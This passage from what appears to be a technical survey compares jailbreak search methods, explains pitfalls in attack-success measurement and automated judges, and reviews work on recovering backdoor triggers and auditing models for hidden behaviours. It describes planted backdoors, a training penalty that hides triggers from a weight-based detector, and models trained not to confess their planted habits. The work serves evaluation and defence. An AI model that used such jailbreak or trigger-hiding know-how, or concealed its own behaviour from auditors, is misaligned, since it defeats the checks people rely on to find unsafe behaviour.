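| FLRT, without gradients | Also inserts and deletes tokens | 33.5% |
| G-PAIR | Revises the auditor's strategy after each rating | 66.2% |
| LogitTilt | Steers the target model's output | 99.5% |
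| WILT | Combines G-PAIR and LogitTilt | 100.0% |

All the methods except the first had the same amount of computation. Both suffix searches did worse than sampling more conversations and keeping the best, which suggests trying plain repetition before optimisation.

G-PAIR adapts PAIR to conversations, with one stated strategy for all three turns. It beat best-of-N by 15 points. Because best-of-N had the same computation but no feedback, this is better evidence that feedback helps than the original PAIR experiments provide. However, some of the lead may come from the auditor learning what the judge rates highly, since the same kind of rating guided the search and measured the result.

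LogitTilt reaches its 99.5% success rate by steering the target model as it generates text, so the figure doesn't measure how well prompts work on their own. At each token, LogitTilt runs the model twice, once normally and once with an instruction to show the behaviour, and samples from a mixture of the two distributions. It excludes tokens that are too unlikely under the unmodified model. The model could therefore have produced the resulting conversations without steering, but the user's messages alone might seldom elicit them. The results for best-of-N and G-PAIR are more relevant to a tester who wants a prompt that works without steering.

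The researchers repeated the comparison in six other settings and report that the findings held. All four target models were small, with about three to four billion parameters, and a model rated the results throughout. The researchers ran FLRT without its usual GCG component and tested neither GCG itself nor EvoPrompt, so the experiments don't rank the three methods in the opening table. LogitTilt needs the model's token probabilities, so it can't run through an interface that returns only text.

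### Why published rates disagree

GCG's attack success rate on Vicuna is 99% in the paper that introduced it, which tested the 7B model, and 56% in the PAIR paper, which tested the 13B model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 90%, 36% and 34% for a single set of attacks on Vicuna-7B, covering 50 requests, depending on how the responses were judged. The three methods were checking for refusal phrases, using a trained classifier, and having Qwen3-30B score how specific and convincing each response was.

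| Judge | Vicuna-7B: GCG | Vicuna-7B: PAIR | Qwen3-8B: GCG | Qwen3-8B: PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 90 | 96 | 74 | 90 |
| Trained classifier | 36 | 44 | 24 | 34 |
| Qwen3-30B with a rubric | 34 | 34 | 28 | 20 |

On Qwen3-8B, PAIR leads under two of the judges and GCG under the third. GCG's lead is only 14 requests to 10, too small to show that it is better, but the numbers in each column vary by more than a factor of two. The largest gap was for an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% by the phrase check and 2.7% by the rubric. The researchers read Vicuna's responses and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English.

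The success rate also depends on which behaviours are tested. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that it included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering would not break the companies' rules under any reasonable reading. In the study that used this set, the unmodified requests succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model.

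The number of searches and responses each method is allowed can by itself decide a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which GCG had a success rate of 31% on Llama-2-13B and a rival method 89%. The comparison scored GCG on one response to its final prompt for each request, but scored the rival on the best of 392 responses. Nguyen and colleagues reversed a ranking by changing the number of attempts. A fixed science-fiction template succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request, while a method that rewrote each request in five parallel searches succeeded on 64%. When they allowed the template five responses and the rewriting method only one search, the template rose to 66% and the rewriting method fell to 16%.

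A "step" also differs between GCG and PAIR. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that GCG runs through its whole budget without stopping early, whereas PAIR's judge checks a response at every iteration.

### What repeated attempts do to a rate

A success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of behaviours elicited at least once. Repeating attempts raises only the second. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds is $1 - (1 - p)^K$. Repetition raises the best-case score in an EvoPrompt search in the same way.

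If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. Two papers could therefore truthfully report success rates of 2% and 87% for the same prompts on the same model.

The formula assumes that every behaviour is equally hard. The next table shows three cases, each with an average rate of 2% per attempt.

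| Attempts per behaviour | Every behaviour has a 2% chance | Half have a 4% chance, half have none | Two in 100 always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% | 2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 2% |

Putting an average rate into the formula can therefore badly overstate the result, while using each behaviour's own measured rate can understate it. If a behaviour has a true chance of one in 500 per attempt, 100 attempts will probably produce no successes, and the formula then gives a zero chance of success for any number of attempts.

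Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by fitting a distribution of chances across behaviours. If $A_n$ is the measured success rate per behaviour after $n$ attempts, their prediction for a larger number $N$ is

$$A_N \approx 1 - (1 - A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ comes from the fit and is small when many behaviours have chances close to zero. Suppose 60% of behaviours have succeeded after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3. The prediction for 1,000 attempts is then about 80%, whereas treating all behaviours as equally hard would give 99.99%. When the researchers predicted results for 1,000 attempts from 100, the average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the method based on each behaviour's measured rate.

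One attack can also overtake another as attempts accumulate. With one attempt per request on GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters did worse than a trained suffix generator, but with 15 attempts they did better. A ranking based on single attempts may not help a tester who can make a hundred.

Attempts also have to differ from one another. In one experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), the prompt was fixed and the target model ran at temperature zero, so the hundred attempts were nearly identical. To check for this, the paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. This ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in its main experiments. Each PAIR stream builds on its failures, so its attempts depend on one another in a more useful way, but the formula doesn't describe them either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises fixing the numbers of attempts in advance and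 reporting the success rate at each, so that a researcher can't pick the most flattering rate afterwards.

Repeating the same prompt is a strong baseline. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama-2-7B 50 unchanged requests 100 times each at an ordinary temperature. The model refused every request in the single-attempt test, but with 100 attempts, half the requests got at least one response that passed the rubric. By the same rubric, GCG succeeded on 18% of requests to this model with one response per request, and PAIR on 8% with at most nine. Chouldechova and colleagues succeeded on 83% of another set of requests by sampling 50 responses to each at a high temperature. The best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same requests, though with a different judge. A search for a fine-tuned behaviour needs the same baseline, with as many responses to ordinary prompts as the search uses.

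### Shared benchmarks and newer models

Two benchmarks from 2024 tried to make success rates comparable. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier work and found that changing the number of tokens the target model may generate could shift a success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixes this number at 512 and provides 510 harmful behaviours, 100 of them for tuning and the rest for testing. Its first comparison covered 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences, and no attack or defence was effective in every case.

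In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) collected 100 harmful behaviours and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic, to catch models that refuse too much. They also published the successful prompts so that others could check them. To choose a judge, they compared six candidates with the majority vote of three experts on 300 responses. The check for refusal phrases matched the experts' verdict on only 56% of the responses, and it counted 64% of the attacks that the experts had marked as failures as successes. The best judge, Llama-3-70B with a purpose-written instruction, matched the experts on 91% but still counted 12% of the failures as successes. JailbreakBench did not fix the attacks' settings, so two entries could use very different budgets.

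Those first results are now dated. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR on models from 2025, using 200 HarmBench behaviours, with ten steps for each attack and ten repetitions. On Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded on 36% of behaviours and PAIR on 98%. On a version of the same model with extra safety training, GCG's success rate rose to 67% and PAIR's fell to 75%. The extra training used attacks written in natural language, which may explain why it helped only against PAIR. Which model looks safer therefore depends on the attack method, even when the behaviours and judge are the same.

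These figures don't show how well GCG does with its usual settings, because it ran for ten steps instead of 500 and tested 128 candidates per step instead of 512. PAIR still needed less computation. On the safety-trained version, it reached half the behaviours with about a quarter of the operations that GCG needed.

PAIR's results on newer models depend just as much on its budget. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), PAIR's usual configuration used 256,000 to 282,000 tokens per attack on Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its success rate dropped substantially when the researchers stopped it at the roughly 9,000 tokens that their own method needed. Tan and colleagues' ten-query results are also success rates for a short search.

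### Transfer between models

A prompt that works on one model may do nothing on another. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested GCG strings on 13 open models. They measured how much each string raised the success rate compared with the same requests without it, so compliance with the plain requests didn't count as transfer.

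Researchers optimised GCG strings on Vicuna and Guanaco, the models that had produced the best transfer in a 2023 study. The strings worked on some other models trained only on example responses. On the six models that had also learned from preferences between responses (versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling), the average increase in success rate was close to zero. Strings didn't even transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Two other methods, BEAST and the genetic algorithm AutoDAN, did no better. The researchers reproduced the 2023 transfer results on the models that both studies tested, so they attribute the difference mainly to their wider choice of models.

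Ehghaghi and colleagues found limited transfer to a newer model. Suffixes optimised on another model reached 15% on Qwen3-8B, and further optimisation hardly helped. (The paper's results name Qwen2.5-0.5B as the other model, but its description of the set-up names Tulu3-8B-DPO.)

If a GCG string makes the bird model mention a heron but does nothing to the original model, used as a control, the fine-tuning may not be the reason. Meade and colleagues show that GCG strings often fail on closely related models anyway. The tester should also run a fresh search on the control model with the same budget. If that search finds a different string that works equally well, GCG can force the output with or without the fine-tuning. A readable prompt is easier to interpret because its meaning is the same for both models.

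### Checking the judge

A judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly passes 2% of responses that don't mention a bird, and its mistakes are independent, 100 attempts on a model that never mentions birds have an 87% chance of producing at least one false success. The success rate alone can't distinguish such errors from a real behaviour.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured the reliability of judges using 6,642 human labels on responses to several attacks, including GCG and PAIR. On a balanced set of genuine and false successes, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance. The test was harder than classifying unfiltered responses, because every response in the set had already passed another judge, which removed most of the obvious refusals. But the responses that remain are the ones that matter after a search, since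 a search returns only responses that have passed a judge.

A best-of-N method with up to 10,000 attempts benefited most from the judges' mistakes. On Gemma-3-1B, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks in one comparison, but the lowest after correction for false successes. By human ratings, responses also did not become consistently more harmful as the attacks continued optimising. Adding more judges did not fix the judging errors because the judges often agreed on the wrong answer. Collecting several passing responses for each behaviour, instead of stopping at the first, made the results more reliable.

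Judges can also miss successes. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight judges the same 900 responses and instructions, and the share they labelled as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three small judges tended to label a harmful answer as evasive if it was written as a story or a history lesson. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled no responses as compliant in a second set of 900. It still agreed with the reference judge on 78% of the labels because most responses were plain refusals. Ehghaghi and colleagues also used Llama-3.1-8B as their judge, though with different instructions.

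High overall agreement is poor evidence that a judge labels rare cases correctly. An easy check is to count how often the judge uses each label. Suppose the labels are "no bird", "a bird the user asked for" and "an unprompted bird". If the judge never uses the last label across thousands of responses, someone should read a sample of the responses it labelled "a bird the user asked for".

Human labels can also correct a rate. Let $t$ be the share of real successes that the judge passes, $f$ the share of failures that it passes, and $a$ the true rate per response. The judge will then report, on average,

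$$r = t\,a + f\,(1 - a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{r - f}{t - f}.$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both succeed half the time and a judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly. The measured success rates are 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on them. For the first model, these figures imply that $t$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.3, so the correction gives $(0.6 - 0.3)/(0.9 - 0.3) = 0.5$. A tester should therefore estimate $t$ and $f$ separately for the bird model and the control model, and for each search method. The people labelling the responses shouldn't know the judge's verdicts or which model wrote each response.

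Gupta and colleagues did a modest check of this kind, labelling 40 conversations by hand and comparing their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and agreement was strongest for very low and very high scores. When judges scored the same conversations five times, the Claude models' scores almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied considerably. Consistent scores can still be wrong, but if a judge is inconsistent, a search can succeed just because an ordinary response got a lucky score.

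The last check is to sample new responses to the final prompt. If a bird appeared in three of five responses during the search but in only eight of 50 new ones, 16% is the better estimate of the prompt's success rate. If none of the 50 mention a bird, the rate could still be as high as about 6% (the 95% upper confidence limit). For a prompt that is supposed to work every time, *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter test that requires every repeat to succeed. A prompt that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of passing with ten repeats.

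## Recovering the trigger of a planted behaviour

A search can elicit a planted behaviour without finding the trigger trained into the model. Competitions and benchmarks measure whether searchers elicit the behaviour and whether they recover the trigger. They give searchers the model and a description of its behaviour, keep the trigger secret, and compare what the searchers find with the real trigger.

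### Two measures of success

*Behaviour success* is how often the found prompts produce the planted behaviour. *Trigger recovery* is how closely those prompts match the trigger in the training data. It can be measured by exact match, the share of the trigger's tokens that appear in the prompt, or text overlap.

Suppose a search on the bird model returns four prompts, and the tester samples 20 responses to each prompt from the bird model and from a control model. The trigger is still "on a clear morning", and the numbers are invented.

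| Found prompt | Birds, bird model | Birds, control model | Trigger words in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sings at dawn? | 20 | 20 | 0 of 4 |
| A string of unrelated word fragments | 20 | 1 | 0 of 4 |
| It's first light. What should I pack? | 13 | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| It's a clear day. What should I pack? | 4 | 0 | 2 of 4 |

A tester who kept only the first two prompts would report 100% behaviour success and zero trigger recovery. The prompt closest to the trigger produces the fewest birds, so it comes last when prompts are ranked by behaviour success. Comparison with the control model reveals that the first prompt is an ordinary question about birds, but it can't establish whether the second and third are related to the trained phrase.

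### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The largest gap between the two measures comes from a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, described in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024). The organisers fine-tuned Pythia, an open family of research models, to output 100 fixed strings, such as damaging system commands. Each string had ten triggers. Participants received all 100 strings and the triggers for 20, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. They also had the weights of both the fine-tuned and original model, which is more than many real auditors would have.

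The organisers measured trigger recovery with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many word sequences two texts share. For each real trigger, they took the highest score among the submitted prompts, then averaged these scores over all the triggers. They measured behaviour success with the BLEU score between the model's output and the target string. The table gives results for the smaller model, which has 1.4 billion parameters.

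| Method | Trigger recovery | Behaviour success |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| Universal adversarial triggers | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA, the method of Jones and colleagues | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team could produce nearly every target string, but its score for recovering the planted triggers was no better than chance. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers score between 0.14 and 0.17 because they share some words with the real ones. Most teams came close to 100% behaviour success, and Maloyan and colleagues note that even simple evolutionary algorithms without gradients could do the same.

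*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes the winners' changes to GCG. The usual loss gives every token of the target string equal weight. Under greedy decoding, one wrong token can make the rest of the output wrong, so the winners put more weight on the least probable tokens. They also tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time to force a target string from 120 seconds to 17 on one graphics card.

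Better optimisation did not lead to the triggers, because other prompts usually made the target string more probable. Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting GCG from real triggers. Only about a third of the triggers in the final models, and 5.5% in the practice models, were local optima, meaning that GCG found no better prompt nearby. A search that maximises the string's probability will therefore usually move away from the trained trigger, even if it starts there. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other objectives meant to favour the real triggers, but none distinguished them from other prompts.

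The team also found that starting a search from the known trigger of one string made it much faster to find a prompt for an unrelated string, sometimes within one to three steps. They couldn't explain why, but the result suggests that the fine-tuning had connected the planted behaviours in some way. Starting from known triggers helped the team force outputs, but not find any of the hidden triggers.

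### Universal backdoors in aligned models

Entrants in a competition the following year came closer to the real triggers. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five versions of Llama-2-7B that the organisers had trained to decline harmful requests. Each version had its own secret trigger, also called a backdoor, that made the model comply with any request it was added to. The organisers had put the trigger into 25% of the training data to make the behaviour strong.

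Each team submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The organisers added each string to 2,300 unseen requests and scored the responses with a reward model, a network trained to give safer responses higher scores. The table gives average scores for the two best teams and, for each model, the best result from any other team.

| Model | No trigger | Real trigger | TML (first place) | Krystof Mitka (second) | Best of the rest |
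|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 | −6.1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 | −5.8 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 | −4.8 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 | −6.0 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 | −1.2 |

**Comparing token embeddings.** Both leading teams reasoned that the tokens of a trigger occur unusually often in the poisoned data, so training should move their embeddings unusually far. All five models started from the same original model and had different triggers, so the teams could look for tokens whose embeddings differed most between models. TML compared each model with each of the other four, listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most in each comparison, and kept the tokens that appeared on all four lists. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for model 1.

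Five-token strings number about 300 million with 50 candidate tokens, compared with about $3 \times 10^{22}$ with the full vocabulary of 32,001. TML used random search on the smaller space, replacing one token at a time and keeping the change if the reward fell.

Mitka also ranked tokens by their embeddings, then searched for the best order by comparing the models' internal representations of each sequence. This entry also involved some guesswork. For model 5, the method found only four fragments of a phrase, and Mitka completed it by hand, after a hint from the organisers that some triggers were readable English.

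**Gradient guidance.** Models 1 and 4 often declined requests in nearly the same words. TML computed a gradient for making that refusal less probable and limited its random search to the 1,024 tokens ranked highest by the gradient. GCG also uses a gradient to shortlist tokens, but its objective is to make a wanted response more probable.

Mitka found model 4's trigger exactly and model 5's except for its final exclamation mark. On models 2, 3 and 5, both teams' strings shared recognisable fragments with the real triggers. On model 1, neither team's string resembled the trigger, but TML's still produced about two-thirds of the trigger's effect on the score.

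On model 4, TML's string had a stronger effect than the real trigger, though the two shared no tokens. In Rando and colleagues' results, a second team also beat the real trigger on this model, with −6.0 against the trigger's −5.2, although they say that no submission other than TML's beat a real trigger.

The results for model 5 show how much comparing embeddings helped. The two teams that did this came close to the real trigger's score, while the best of the other teams reached only −1.2. The third-placed entry, a genetic algorithm with GCG as one of its steps, found a string that barely changed this model's responses, so searching by behaviour alone was not enough here. But an auditor will seldom have five models built from the same original model with different triggers, and Rando and colleagues name this as the main weakness of the winning methods.

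### Readable prompts in ContextBench

A later benchmark, *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a search can recover triggers with readable text. Its ten models include the competition's five. *ContextBench* used GCG and a variant called Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), which penalises improbable text. EPO keeps the best prompt for each of several penalty strengths, so the tester can choose between strong prompts and fluent ones.

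Three of the other models had been trained to answer science questions wrongly when a password appeared. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower". EPO recovered the one-word password in 5.1% of the prompts examined and GCG in 2.5%, a difference of one or two prompts, since there were at most 50 for each method. Neither method recovered the longer passwords.

Graham and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any signal until the whole password is present. It is the same local-minimum problem as with "clear" and "morning". On the competition models, EPO sometimes elicited the behaviour without the trigger, for example by replacing the question with a different one.

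The triggers of the remaining two models were kinds of text rather than fixed phrases. One model answered wrongly when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. EPO's prompts never resembled such logs closely enough for GPT-4o to mistake them for real triggers. The other model printed a hostile phrase in response to news headlines from after mid-2023. EPO's headlines averaged 1.1 out of 10 for how well they fitted this description, and GCG's scored 0. Still, some of EPO's headlines mentioned the war in Ukraine, which could help a human reader guess the period.

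For the audit model, the researchers also changed what the search optimised for. They trained a linear probe (a simple classifier on the model's internal activations) to recognise the trigger, then used EPO to search for text that the probe scored highly. The resulting prompts were much closer to real audit logs and produced wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. EPO could therefore find the trigger when given a better signal. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which someone searching for an unknown trigger doesn't have.

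### Better recovery of short triggers

Other experiments have recovered multi-token triggers more often. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained to give unusually long responses after a trigger. It compared class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), a method for reconstructing triggers, with a baseline called ML.

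| Trigger | CSO | ML baseline |
|---|---|---|
| "seriously" (one token) | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| "Tell me seriously" (three tokens) | 212 of 240 | 87 of 240 |
| "Briefly" (two tokens) | 65 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

These totals combine the results for each model and data set. The paper describes the counts as runs, but the number of cases for each model and data set is always ten times the number of tokens in the trigger. The counts may therefore be of recovered tokens rather than complete triggers, in which case 212 of 240 would not mean that the method found the whole phrase 88% of the time. *CSO-LLM* (2026) found the same pattern in its own tests, with the largest lead over other methods on the three-token trigger.

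The one-token result also contrasts with ContextBench, where GCG and EPO almost always missed a one-word password. The two studies used different models, behaviours and objectives, and it isn't clear which of these differences explains the contrast.

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop much like PAIR's. Llama-3.3-70B proposes a trigger pattern and inserts it into clean examples. The target model's loss then measures how strongly the pattern pushes the model towards the planted label, and Llama revises its instructions accordingly. The target is BERT, an older model used here to classify text rather than generate it.

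The proposer first reads the training data, including the poisoned examples. In the published example, the trigger was the rare abbreviation "cf". Llama identified it from the training data in the first round, before receiving any feedback, and later rounds confirmed that adding it changed BERT's label. This result supports reading the fine-tuning data first, if it is available, but is poor evidence that a language model can find a trigger by querying the target model.

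Zhang and colleagues measured success by how well they could remove the behaviour using the proposed triggers. They retrained BERT on examples that combined these triggers with the correct labels, which reduced the average attack success rate from 93% to 14%. Removing the behaviour this way doesn't require the exact trigger. The researchers suggest that sentence triggers were easier to remove because part of the sentence can be enough to activate the behaviour. Feedback mattered more when the trigger was harder to spot. Without it, the attack success rate after retraining was 8 percentage points higher for a rare word, 58 points higher for a sentence and 71 points higher for a grammatical pattern.

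### More than one trigger

If part of a trigger can set off the planted behaviour, a search for the trigger has more than one correct answer. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They planted behaviours using three published methods, then made ten alternative triggers for each, using rules that split words by syllable or number of characters. The alternatives also set off the planted behaviour, and the researchers conclude that a trigger is not unique.

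They say that the trigger's position hardly matters either, but in their figures one method on Llama is a clear exception. Its success rate was 66% with the trigger at the start of the prompt and 18% with it at the end. The other two methods' success rates on that model stayed between 56% and 70% wherever the trigger was.

Triggers made by splitting words are probably similar to the trained ones, so this experiment shows that strings similar to a trigger can also work, but not that arbitrary words can. TML's string for model 4 is stronger evidence that a prompt can work with no overlap with the trained trigger, but it may have overcome the trained refusal as an ordinary jailbreak does, without using the planted trigger.

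So "the trigger" can mean two things. One is the phrase in the training data, which is a fact about the model's history. The other is the set of inputs that now cause the behaviour. If $r_m(x)$ is the rate at which prompt $x$ produces the behaviour in the fine-tuned model and $r_c(x)$ the rate in a control model, this set is

$$T_\delta = \{x : r_m(x) - r_c(x) \geq \delta\},$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest difference that the tester cares about. The trained phrase normally belongs to this set, but nothing guarantees that it has the highest rate. A search that sees only behaviour has no way of knowing which member was in the training data.

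A tester can describe the set of triggering inputs by varying a prompt that works. Suppose "on a clear morning" produces birds in 20 of 20 responses, "one clear morning" in 19, "on a bright morning" in 14 and "on a clear evening" in 2, while the control model produces almost none. The trigger is then roughly any mention of a fine morning. This description is more useful than an exact phrase for predicting when users will see the behaviour. A filter that blocked only "on a clear morning" would miss most of the triggering inputs.

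The exact phrase is still useful because it can help locate the poisoned examples in a training set and may reveal what the person who planted the behaviour intended.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Fine-tuning may leave evidence of the trigger that can be found without searching for a prompt that works. A model might memorise its trigger and sometimes write it out when generating text from an empty prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, on this idea in 2026. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to Harry Potter. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it lacked the obsessive tone, so it would not have activated the behaviour. A fixed phrase may be easier for a model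 to reproduce than a tone.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The test models were small, mainly SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, each with about 360 million parameters. They had learned to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, but to agree with the user when a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came before the question.

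The method looks for tokens to which fine-tuning has made the early layers unusually sensitive. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a clean fine-tuned model, and let $x_k$ be the vector with which token $k$ reaches that matrix, measured on the original model. The score is

$$\sigma(k) = \|\Delta W x_k\|, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

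Here $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\sigma(k)$ when the method compares clean models with one another. This correction is essential because different fine-tunes of the same original model tend to amplify the same tokens. The uncorrected scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78 across the vocabulary. In one test, the method found the trigger in all three models with the correction and in none without it.

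The method takes each token's highest $z$ across the early layers and returns the top-ranked token, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. In all 14 ordinary test models, that token came from the real trigger. For "Quartz ledger:" it returned "ledger", which ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. The 14 models covered only six trigger phrases, because Khilar trained several models on each. The training data also included decoys, such as "Quartz tally:", that shared a word with the trigger but were paired with correct answers, so the method couldn't succeed just by detecting an unusual prefix.

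An auditor recovers only one token of the trigger phrase and has to test possible completions. That token could still help a prompt search considerably. If the auditor recovered "morning" from the bird model's weights, GCG could keep that word fixed and search for the others, so it would not have to find "clear" and "morning" together. The token is also useful without the rest of the phrase. On six models, deleting it from every prompt reduced the trigger's success rate from 100% to an average of 5%.

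The method requires extensive access, though of a different kind from prompt search. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, the original model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of the original, which can be trained on an unrelated task, but doesn't need any poisoned examples. The method also works when the token embeddings stay fixed during fine-tuning, as they did in all these models, whereas the winners of the 2024 competition relied on changes in the embeddings.

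Someone who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar added a training penalty that kept the trigger's scores low in the early layers. Recovery fell from two of two models to none at every penalty strength, while the planted behaviour still worked every time. The method also has no results on larger models, and all the tests used one artificial task with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples.

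The weights can also record a trigger without showing how it works. Restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the planted behaviour working 97% of the time. In another case, the method still ranked the trigger first even though the behaviour had disappeared after further training. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly found that the internal features that detect a trigger need not control the behaviour. A token read from the weights is therefore evidence of what the training data contained, but the auditor still has to run the model to find out whether the token has any effect.

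## Auditing for an unknown behaviour, and what an empty search shows

An auditor who receives the bird model without any hint can't yet run GCG, PAIR or EvoPrompt, because GCG needs a target string, PAIR's attacker model needs a goal, and EvoPrompt needs a fitness score. The auditor first has to guess that the model might mention birds for no reason.

### Finding a hypothesis to test

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a language-model agent that used interpretability tools, which inspect a model's internal activations, to investigate a target model. The agent suspected that the model had a harmless habit of recommending bottled water too often, then tested this hypothesis and confirmed it. Prompt search, like the Bloom tool of Gupta and colleagues, helps mainly with testing a hypothesis.

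OpenAI looks for hypotheses in real conversations, because some failures appear only under the full range of real use. It uses reasoning models to find signs in users' reactions that a response didn't help, and then to diagnose what went wrong. This can uncover a behaviour that nobody thought to test for, but only after release. It would also probably miss the bird habit if users didn't mind it.

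### AuditBench: an agent that has to guess the behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent can identify a planted behaviour without a description of it. The paper used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, becoming peppier as a conversation continues, or defending the dignity of inanimate objects.

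Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing the model as behaving this way. Many of the models readily admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to confess. An automated attacker extracted confessions, and a language model rewrote them without the admissions. In half of the cases, the researchers trained the model to imitate the rewritten responses. In the rest, they used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also trains the model away from the original confessions.

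The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could chat with the target model and set its system prompt. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The table gives the share of successful runs for some of these sets.

| Tools available to the agent | Successful runs |
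|---|---|
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat and one sampling tool, with the agent writing the inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model writing the inputs | 51.6% |
| Chat and user sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |

Of the three sampling tools, prefilling gives the target model the first words of its response, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue raw text without chat formatting. None of these tools helped when the agent had to write the inputs itself. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. With prefilling, the agent often chose opening words that the target model would probably have written anyway. The helper model wrote a varied set of inputs, ran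 them all and returned the results, so the agent no longer had to think of inputs itself.

These success rates come from lenient scoring, because a run counts as successful even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have to test all ten.

Text completion with a helper succeeded much more often on models trained on documents than on those trained on conversations. Its success rate was 86.6% on document-trained models that had learned to imitate the rewritten responses, and 82.6% on those trained with KTO. Document-trained models make up half of the suite, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of about 31% on the conversation-trained models. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and then with KTO, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. Nine of the twelve added tools did worse than plain chat on that group, and none improved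 on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Text completion suits document-trained models because, like their training, it uses plain text rather than chat. An outside auditor usually doesn't know how a model acquired its habits, so they can't tell which of these rates applies.

One set of models gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through plain chat, but with user sampling and a helper model it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. When the target model had to write user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the condition before the agent had any hypothesis about the behaviour. The agent then compared how the target model treated people from different AI companies.

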